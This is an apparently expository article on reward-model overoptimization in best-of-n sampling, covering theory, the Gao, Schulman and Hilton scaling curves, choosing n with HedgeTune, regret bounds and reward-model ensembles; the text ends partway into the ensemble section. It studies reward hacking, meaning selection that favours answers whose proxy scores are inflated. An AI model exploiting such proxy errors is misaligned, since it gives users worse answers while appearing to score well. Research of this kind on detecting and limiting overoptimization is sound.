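# Selection methods that reduce reward-model exploitation in best-of-n sampling

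## Best-of-n sampling and why true quality can fall as n grows

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking, improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes n independent answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method requires only samples from the language model, and developers use it both to answer questions and to select good examples for further training.

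The weak point of best-of-n sampling is the score, which is only an estimate of how good an answer is. When n is small, the top-scoring answer is usually better than one picked at random. As n grows, this benefit can shrink, and past some point a larger n may give worse answers than a smaller one, even though it uses more compute. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent or delay this decline. Which of them can work depends on what causes the decline, since an unreliable score is not enough to cause it on its own.

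The language model that writes the candidate answers is called the reference model, and the scorer is called the reward model. The reward model is typically another language model that outputs a single number, trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Its output is called the proxy score because it stands in for true quality, which means correctness in mathematics and human preference in conversation. Measuring true quality on thousands of answers is expensive, so experimenters often use a larger or more trusted scorer, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as true quality.

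*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a reference model with 1.2 billion parameters answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small reward model with 12 million parameters ranked its answers. With n = 1, the output was a ramble about mussels (proxy score −0.19, gold score −0.52). With n = 10, it was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48), the answer most people would give. With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). When the proxy score of the selected answer keeps rising while its true quality falls, this is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

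The curve for a single question is jagged, and this one rises again. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was "a pothole", with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the score for "a sponge". Few people would rank the pothole higher, which shows that a gold reward model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

### How far selection can move the answers

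Best-of-n selects from n answers drawn from the reference model, so its chance of returning a particular answer is at most n times the chance of getting that answer in a single draw. If the reference model writes a disastrous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, however high its score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case where no two different answers have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than answer y, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability

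$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n .$$

The difference $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is the reference model's probability of generating y. Factoring it out of the expression leaves a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so best-of-n sampling makes y at most n times as likely as the reference model does.

The usual summary of the whole shift is the KL divergence, measured in nats: take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each answer, and average it over the selected answers. Let u be the percentile of an answer's proxy score among the reference model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a random answer u is uniform. The highest of n uniform draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by $nu^{n-1}$. Under that density $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, and therefore

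$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. Once n is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that the n draws contain no repeats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula can be far off for multiple choice, but it is close for long free-form text, where any particular wording is improbable. The discrepancy is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where δ is the probability of the most likely single answer.

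### Overestimation without decline

The selected answer's proxy score is usually too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. More candidates mean more chances for the proxy to overestimate one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same effect in models that turn images and instructions into actions, with larger n increasingly favouring candidates with over-optimistic scores.

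It is tempting to conclude that true quality must therefore fall. It need not, and a small calculation shows why. Let true quality X and the error Z be independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy score be X + Z. This is a poor reward model, since half the variation in its scores is noise. The largest of n standard normal draws averages 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. The proxy score has standard deviation √2, so the winning score averages 2.50 and 4.58 respectively. To find how much of a score s is real, one can use an identity that Gao and colleagues prove for normal variables:

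$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The selected answer's true quality is then 1.25 at n = 16 and 2.29 at n = 1,000, an improvement of a full standard deviation, even though the overestimate also grows from 1.25 to 2.29. With a larger error, true quality rises more slowly but still rises. If the error has nine times the variance of true quality, the selected answer's true quality goes from 0.56 to 1.03.

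A widening gap between proxy score and true quality is an unreliable warning on its own, because the gap also widens in harmless cases. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in true quality in their data and inferred that their reward models' errors could not have been of this well-behaved kind.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A high score can be a poor guide to true quality if the error is occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential; formally, $e^{tx}\Pr(Z>x)$ goes to infinity for every t > 0. The Pareto distribution, a common model of large fortunes, is heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the reason is usually one extreme value, not two fairly large ones. If the errors have heavy tails and true quality does not, then an extremely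 high score is most likely due to an extreme error, and the answer is otherwise ordinary.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that true quality and error are independent, consider only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and let the threshold rise. This closely approximates best-of-n, since the winning score passes any attainable threshold once n is large enough. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, expected true quality returns to the reference model's average. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, expected true quality grows without bound.

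If the reward model's error is independent of true quality, increasing n can bring the average quality of the selected answer back down to that of a single random draw, but not below it, because a better answer with the same error always has at least as good a chance of being selected. Independent error therefore can't explain a fall below the average quality at n = 1, whatever the shape of the tails.

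The evidence so far suggests that real reward models probably don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found scored only about 2 points above the Llama model's average, and its log-probability under that model was around −1,340. Because best-of-n can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold, it would not find this sequence at any conceivable n.

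The paper acknowledges that these tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The more important problem, which the paper also acknowledges, is that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

### Errors that gather among the top scores

In practice, a reward model's errors depend on the answer. It may score good answers consistently but bad ones erratically, giving most bad answers low scores and a few very high ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this situation for tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n then succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

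Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The largest of m such scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. When n is small the square root is small too, and the means decide the race. When n is large the standard deviations decide it. So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy at first rises with n, then falls, and in the limit goes to zero. No heavy tail is involved. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate scale of the reversal:

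$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

To leading order, n* is where the incorrect maximum catches up, not the exact n at which accuracy peaks. It is also extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7, but if the larger standard deviation is 1.25, n* is close to 3,000. Accuracy may therefore start to fall at very different n for two reward models that score ordinary answers similarly.

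Under the same analysis, accuracy can also change in other ways as n grows. It falls from the start if incorrect answers have both the higher mean score and the larger spread, and rises throughout if correct answers have both. If correct answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy falls first and then recovers. Yano and colleagues used six well-ranked reward models to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems drawn from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Correct answers had the higher mean score across the settings they summarize, and incorrect answers often had the larger variance, though not for every reward model. When both hold, accuracy rises and then falls. Normal curves fit real scores only approximately, so the formula is more useful for explaining these patterns than for predicting accuracy on a given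 problem.

### The rank example

An even simpler case isolates the mechanism and can be worked out by hand. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing each score with its percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer, doesn't change which answer is selected. Khalaf and colleagues make the same simplification in their theory. Suppose true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and is 0 above that. The reward model is then perfect on 95% of answers, but the 5% with the highest scores are worthless. These could be fluent nonsense of a kind missing from the training data.

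Best-of-n does well only if none of the n draws falls in the top 5%, which has probability $0.95^n$. When that happens, the best draw averages $0.95\cdot n/(n+1)$. Expected true quality is the product,

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot 0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

| n | Mean percentile of the selected answer | Chance of at least one worthless top-5% answer among the n | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5% | 0.451 |
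| 4 | 0.800 | 19% | 0.619 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 56% | 0.394 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 96% | 0.035 |

True quality peaks at n = 4, falls below its no-selection level by n = 16, and is almost gone by n = 64, while the proxy percentile rises steadily.

Ordinary evaluation would hardly reveal the problem. This reward model ranks two random answers correctly about 90% of the time, which is very good by usual standards, and its mean squared error on the reference model's answers is 0.048. Both figures are averages over typical answers, but best-of-n with a large n returns very atypical ones.

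There is a general statement behind this. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the mean squared error by at most n, and the average error of the selected answer is at most $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where ε² is the mean squared error over the reference model's answers. In the rank example at n = 16 the limit is 0.87, and the actual overestimate is 0.55. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a guarantee for best-of-n around this quantity. They bound how far the selected answer falls short of what a better policy would produce. Their bound holds once n is large enough, and up to constants it is the sum of two parts:

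$$R_{\max}\cdot\frac{C\,\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and C measures coverage: it is large when the reference model gives little probability to the answers the better policy would produce. The part that shrinks with n reflects the growing chance that the candidates include a good answer, and the part that grows with n is the risk of picking an error.

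Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, since an upper bound alone could be too pessimistic. For every level of reward-model error up to a fixed size, there are problems on which the shortfall grows like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and in the normal example above, with the same kind of average error, more answers always helped. Whether more answers help depends on which answers the errors affect, which can't be determined from the reward model's average error.

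### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this fall in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, keeping the rest for validation. Finally, they ran best-of-n with the proxies and tracked the gold scores of the selected answers. A great advantage of this design is that "true quality", meaning the gold score, is available for every answer at any n.

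Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gold score, measured from the reference model's average, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant α sets the initial slope, and β sets the strength of the decline. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. This form was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and still fit when later tested at n up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. That is unusually strong support for an empirical law in this field, but the formula is a fit and has no theoretical derivation.

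The peak can be hard to locate in terms of n, because a small change in d corresponds to a large change in n. A peak at d = 2 (4 nats) means n is about 147, while a peak at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) means n is about 1,400, so a 25% increase in d takes nearly ten times as many answers. For the same reason, quality declines slowly as n grows past the peak. If the peak is at d = 2, the gain disappears completely only at d = 4, which would take more than 20 million answers. In the rank example, 64 answers were enough to ruin the result. Both cases are called "overoptimization", but a remedy that is adequate for one might be useless for the other.

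With the amount of data fixed, α and β changed smoothly as reward models grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. β fell, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More training comparisons also raised gold scores and weakened the decline, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter reference model started out better than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

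Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model against the reward model, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Changes to the answers that don't affect quality also add to the divergence.

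Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models and measured the effect of training data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and took n up to 8,192 on 128 test prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew with M, but with rapidly diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted this growth with an R² of 0.992, and $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearly the better fit.

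Their theoretical model explains the shape. If true qualities are normal with standard deviation σ, no method of selection can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence spent and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Pushing K beyond the logarithm of the effective number of comparisons buys nothing. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, doubling the comparisons justifies at most about a doubling of n. This is a ceiling on the gain; it does not by itself predict a fall.

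A model judged quality in all of these curves. Gao and colleagues noted that their gold and proxy reward models might share mistakes that people and reward models do not, and that human labels can also miss what people want. Tasks with checkable answers avoid the first problem, and accuracy still falls on them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with an open reward model called OASST. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. On hard reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, which looks more like the rank example than like Gao and colleagues' gentle parabola.

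### Four yardsticks

A method meant to reduce this behaviour can do well in some respects and poorly in others, so it helps to distinguish four quantities.

The turning point is the n at which true quality is highest, which is n = 4 in the rank example. Khalaf and colleagues call it the hacking threshold and give conditions under which true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. For methods with a different strength setting, such as a penalty weight, the turning point is the value of that setting that gives the highest true quality.

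Peak quality is the height of the curve at that point, 0.619 in the rank example. It has to be read together with the loss from the peak to the largest n tested. Yu and colleagues report both, which are usually the most informative pair of numbers in a paper of this kind. Loss alone is easy to game, because choosing among the candidates at random gives no loss but also no gain. Loss also depends on the largest n tested. In the rank example it is 0.225 if the largest n is 16 and 0.584 if it is 64, so a small loss over a short range proves little. Researchers commonly estimate the whole curve from one stored pool of answers, which makes it practical to test a long range.

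A method's drawbacks include the computation for writing and scoring the answers, any additional models, the labels needed to fit a setting, and the gains that caution gives up when the reward model is reliable. In the rank example, always stopping at n = 4 is the ideal policy. But if the reward model had also been right about the top 5%, this policy would have given a true quality of 0.80, compared with 0.985 for 64 answers.

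## Limiting n: the simplest remedy

The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop drawing answers before it begins. If true quality peaks at n = 4, as in the rank example, a developer can draw four answers to each question instead of sixteen. This saves compute and needs no extra model or new selection rule. A more elaborate method therefore has to beat best-of-n at its best n, because beating it at a very large n may only mean avoiding damage that a smaller n would also have avoided.

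Published comparisons don't always use best-of-n with a well-chosen n as the baseline. Huang and colleagues tuned the strength setting of their own algorithm but compared it with best-of-n at a fixed n of 8,192. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) remark that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than that algorithm in practice or did as well with fewer answers.

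The right limit on n depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues sampled answers to GSM8K problems from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and tested several reward models at n = 8,192. With OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6% below Phi-3-Mini's own. With reward models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, it was 12.1% and 13.1% above. A limit low enough for OASST could lose part of the gain from the two larger reward models.

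### One peak or several

Choosing n is easy when the curve of true quality has a single peak, because one can raise n until quality starts to fall and then stop. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to this effect. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The selected answer's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected true quality is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du .$$

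The theorem treats n as continuous and places two conditions on the selection method. When the strength setting increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must rise with u, so that probability always moves towards higher scores. The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting must also rise with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions because the ratio between $n_2$ and a smaller $n_1$ is proportional to $u^{n_2-n_1}$, and the derivative is $1/n + \ln u$. If true quality is also bounded, the theorem implies that f(n) either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. That leaves the same four shapes as in Yano and colleagues' analysis: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise (which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking), and decline from the start.

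As printed, the theorem is too strong because it covers any bounded true quality. Suppose answers between the 30th and 50th percentiles and between the 90th and 95th have true quality 1, and all others have 0. Then $f(n) = 0.5^n - 0.3^n + 0.95^n - 0.9^n$. This rises from 0.250 at n = 1 to 0.253 at n = 2, drops to 0.212 at n = 5, and climbs to 0.259 at n = 13 before its final decline. Someone who stopped at the first fall would settle on n = 2. The proof counts the sign changes of a function that varies with n, but the result it relies on requires a fixed function.

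A weaker statement does hold. Integrating by parts gives

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^{n}\,du .$$

The factor −ln u is positive, and as n varies, an integral against $u^n$ changes sign at most as often as the rest of its integrand does. So f(n) changes direction at most as often as r(u) does, if a sudden jump in r counts as a steep slope. When true quality rises with the proxy score up to some percentile and falls beyond it, f(n) has at most one peak. Such a rise and fall seems plausible for many reward models, but confirming it for a given model requires true scores.

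Khalaf and colleagues also give a shortcut for determining the shape of the curve from the slope of r(u) at its two ends. It fails on the rank example, where r(u) rises at the bottom of the scale and is flat at the top. The shortcut classifies this pattern as steady improvement.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for finding the peak from data. For best-of-n it has four steps:

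1. Draw m answers from the reference model and score each one twice, with the reward model and with a trusted scorer that stands for true quality.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile among the m scores. This produces pairs of a percentile u and a true quality r(u).
3. Find the n at which a small increase no longer changes expected true quality:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0 .$$

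4. Round the solution to the nearest whole number.

With finite data the integral becomes a sum over the m pairs, and a standard root-finding method such as bisection solves the equation.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from answers below that threshold to answers above it. The threshold is the 78th percentile when n = 4 and the 94th when n = 16. At the best n, the true quality gained above the threshold exactly offsets the true quality lost below it.

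In the rank example, where r(u) = u up to 0.95 and 0 beyond, the equation reduces to

$$\frac{1}{n(n+1)} = -\ln 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\quad n(n+1) \approx 19.5 \quad\text{and}\quad n \approx 3.94 .$$

This rounds to 4, the peak in the earlier table. The peak is fairly flat, with true quality at n = 3 and n = 5 within 0.01 of its highest value. Halving or doubling n lowers true quality by about 0.05 or 0.06. More generally, if the top fraction q of answers is worthless, the best n makes n(n + 1) close to 1/q, so it is roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$. With a reward model that has a hundred times fewer worthless top answers, the best n would be only about ten times larger.

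Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on an invented case where true quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Expected true quality is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, tied, and HedgeTune found this peak. In a more realistic test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the reward model's ordering among its highest-scoring summaries. HedgeTune again found the peak, but results from one prompt can't show whether the chosen n would suit others.

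They also trained proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs, and used them on 800 prompts. In these experiments, an ordinary search over settings found the peak whenever there was one. When a proxy disagreed with true quality throughout, the best policy was to return a random answer.

The main burden is obtaining the true scores, which a developer needs only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If that scorer shares the proxy's mistakes, the chosen n will be too large or too small, and the developer won't be able to detect the error from the data.

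A larger n also requires more labels, because it puts nearly all the weight on a few top-scoring answers. With weights $nu^{n-1}$, m labelled answers are equivalent to about $m(2n-1)/n^2$ equally weighted ones. For estimating true quality, 10,000 labels are therefore equivalent to about 4,400 at n = 4, but only about 200 at n = 100.

The equation in step 3 holds at a peak but also at the bottom of a dip, where n is the worst choice, and it has no solution when quality only rises or only falls as n grows. It is safer to use the same pairs to estimate f(n) at every n of interest and choose the n with the highest estimate. This requires no further labels and doesn't assume a single peak.

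### When one n does not fit all prompts

A single n for every prompt is a compromise. Suppose half of all prompts behave like the rank example, and on the other half the reward model orders answers perfectly, so true quality is n/(n + 1). The best common value is n = 6, with an average true quality of 0.728. Using n = 4 on the first half and n = 64 on the second would raise the average to 0.802.

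Real prompts may differ far more than this, because the reversal in Yano and colleagues' normal model is so sensitive to the spread of incorrect answers' scores. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. HedgeTune could in principle run on each prompt separately, but it would need true scores for that prompt's answers, and a developer who had those could simply return the answer with the best true score.

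The best n can also change when the questions change. If new kinds of question raise the share of worthless answers in the rank example from 5% to 20%, the best n falls to 2. Keeping n = 4 gives a true quality of 0.262, below the 0.320 of a single unselected answer. If the share instead falls to 1%, keeping n = 4 gives 0.761, while n = 10 would give 0.814. The percentiles of the proxy score look the same in both cases, so a developer would need fresh true scores to notice either change.

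### Balancing search against error

The two-part bound that Huang and colleagues proved for best-of-n also shows how the best n should scale with the quality of the two models. It limits the regret, which is the gap in expected true quality between best-of-n and some better policy, the comparator. Without constants, logarithms and the reward range, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

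where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model, π* is the comparator and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. C measures coverage as an average: it is how many times likelier the comparator makes an answer than the reference model does, averaged over the comparator's answers.

C/n is the search term and ε√n the exploitation term. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

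$$n = \left(\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, on a scale where true quality runs from 0 to 1, the best n is about 159. The search term is then 0.063 and the exploitation term is 0.126, so the regret is about 0.19. Halving ε raises the best n to about 252 and lowers the regret to 0.12.

This formula is a poor way to set n. Restoring only the logarithm in the search term raises the best n in the example from 159 to about 440 and the regret from 0.19 to 0.31. C and ε are also unknown until they are measured. In the rank example, ε² is 0.048, and a comparator that draws evenly from the 90th to the 95th percentile has C = 20. The bound then never falls below 1.86, although true quality never exceeds 1. Anyone with enough true scores to estimate ε could estimate the whole curve instead.

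The bound is more useful for judging whether any method could do better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Huang and colleagues prove that no method, however much compute it uses, can guarantee a regret below the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. In the example, that is 0.032, about a sixth of the bound for best-of-n. As the reward model improves, this lower limit shrinks in proportion to ε, while the bound for best-of-n shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

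They also prove that this slower rate reflects a real weakness of best-of-n. For every n, there is a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-n has regret of at least order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. No algorithm has enough information to match the comparator when n is too small, but a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to select rare answers with large errors. Increasing n to widen the search therefore also makes the method less cautious.

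In the theorem as stated, however, the bad problem may depend on n. Any rule that sets n from C and ε alone will therefore fail on some problem, but the theorem does not settle how well someone could do by tuning n against true scores on the problem at hand.

Best-of-n does much better under a stricter coverage condition called uniform coverage. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest ratio, over all answers, of the comparator's probability to the reference model's. Huang and colleagues show that once n is at least $C_\infty$, the search term falls as $e^{-n/C_\infty}$. Choosing n near $C_\infty\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ then reduces the regret to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $C_\infty = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, n = 46 gives a regret of about 0.08.

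For tasks with only correct and incorrect answers, the two kinds of coverage can coincide. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a comparator that produces only the reference model's correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so C and $C_\infty$ are both 10. For graded answers, they can differ greatly. A comparator that raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a C of about 2 but a $C_\infty$ of 1,000.

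### Expected reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block accept this mathematics but dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal in practice. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithm. Win rate here is how often the selected answer beats a random answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Sriraman and Block's setting differs from Huang and colleagues' in three ways.

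| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Expected true quality | Win rate against the reference model |
| Reward-model error | Mean squared error of the scores | Share of random pairs in the wrong order |
| Coverage | Average ratio C, or largest ratio $C_\infty$ | Comparator's probability in excess of M times the reference model's |
| Tuned best-of-n | Suboptimal under C, near-optimal under $C_\infty$ | Optimal up to a logarithm |

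Write $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ for the share of random pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, where a tie in only one of the two orderings counts as half an error. Write $\mathcal{E}_M$ for the total probability by which the comparator exceeds M times the reference model. The regret in win rate is then at most of the order of

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{M}, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})} .$$

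The proof first trims the comparator so that no answer is more than M times as likely as under the reference model, which adds a loss of at most $\mathcal{E}_M$. Accepting or rejecting n candidates at random can imitate the trimmed comparator, with a failure probability of about $e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-n takes the candidate with the highest proxy score, so it wins at least as often as the imitation under the proxy's ordering. The remaining loss comes from switching between the proxy's ordering and the true one. Since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as under the reference model, its share of misordered comparisons is at most $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$.

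Sriraman and Block's lower bound applies to every method that only draws answers from the reference model and scores them. For any error level ε below one half, some problems have regret of at least order $M\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M$, even with the best possible M. This matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. They also show that matching some comparators takes on the order of M draws even with a perfect reward model, so best-of-n wastes little compute.

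Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of error measure. For a given mean squared error ε², the worst case at a particular n is a reward model that overrates the top 1/n of answers by ε√n each. With ε = 0.01 and n = 159, it overrates the top 0.6% of answers by 0.126. Mean squared error can be small even when a few answers have large errors, and Huang and colleagues' lower bound for large n relies on errors in rare answers.

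The rest of the difference comes from the goal, which is win rate instead of true quality. Sriraman and Block observe that the earlier lower bounds depend on rare answers with high true quality, which hardly affect win rate. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An answer at the 99th percentile is worth only about 0.099, but it beats 99% of the reference model's answers, compared with 99.95% for the best answer. A method that picks this answer instead of the best one loses about 90% of the achievable true quality but less than one percentage point of win rate.

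There are good reasons to prefer pairwise error to mean squared error. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not the answer that best-of-n selects, and reward models usually learn from comparisons. But Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true quality. A small value of one error also doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. If many answers are nearly tied, a tiny amount of noise can misorder a large share of pairs while the squared error stays close to zero.

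The choice between win rate and expected true quality depends on the task. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developers ask people which of two replies they prefer. Expected true quality is better when the size of the difference matters, as in a search for faster computer code. When answers are either right or wrong, the two goals agree up to a constant factor, and both papers' results support best-of-n with a tuned n. Huang and colleagues' main experiments used only such tasks, and Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, so neither paper tests the disagreement on tasks with degrees of quality, where it matters most.

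Optimality for win rate doesn't make a large n safe. In the rank example, the win rate is 0.50 at n = 1, 0.66 at n = 4 and 0.43 at n = 16, so it peaks at the same n as expected true quality. That reward model misorders almost 10% of pairs, and at this error rate $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ alone exceeds 1 by n = 11, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. "Optimal" here means that no other method can have a much stronger guarantee under the same assumptions, and with an ordinary reward model that guarantee may be very weak.

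Many evaluations compare answers with those of an opponent that is a strong outside model rather than the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend their upper bound to this case by assuming that the opponent is at most L times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer. The error term then grows by a factor of L. They criticize a similar assumption about the comparator in Huang and colleagues' analysis as unrealistic for long answers, and they leave open whether the opponent must satisfy such a bound.

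## Scoring each answer with several reward models

Limiting n makes the reward model's errors less likely to affect which answer is selected, but it doesn't reduce the errors themselves. A developer can also try to reduce them by scoring every candidate with several reward models, called an ensemble, and selecting on a combination of their scores.

The simplest ensemble consists of k copies of one reward model, trained on the same preference data with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the last layer, which produces the score. The copies agree on ordinary answers because the data largely determine those scores, but the data may not determine the scores of unusual answers, and each copy then generalizes differently. When one copy gives an answer a very high score and the others don't, that score is therefore suspect.

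Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1(y), \dots, r_k(y)$ that the models give an answer y:

- the mean, $\bar r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i(y)$;
- the worst case, $\min_i r_i(y)$, which is the lowest of the k scores;
- the uncertainty-weighted score, $\bar r(y) - \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2$, which subtracts λ times the variance across the models.

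Best-of-n then returns the candidate with the highest combined score. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are pessimistic because they lower an answer's combined score when the models' scores for it differ.

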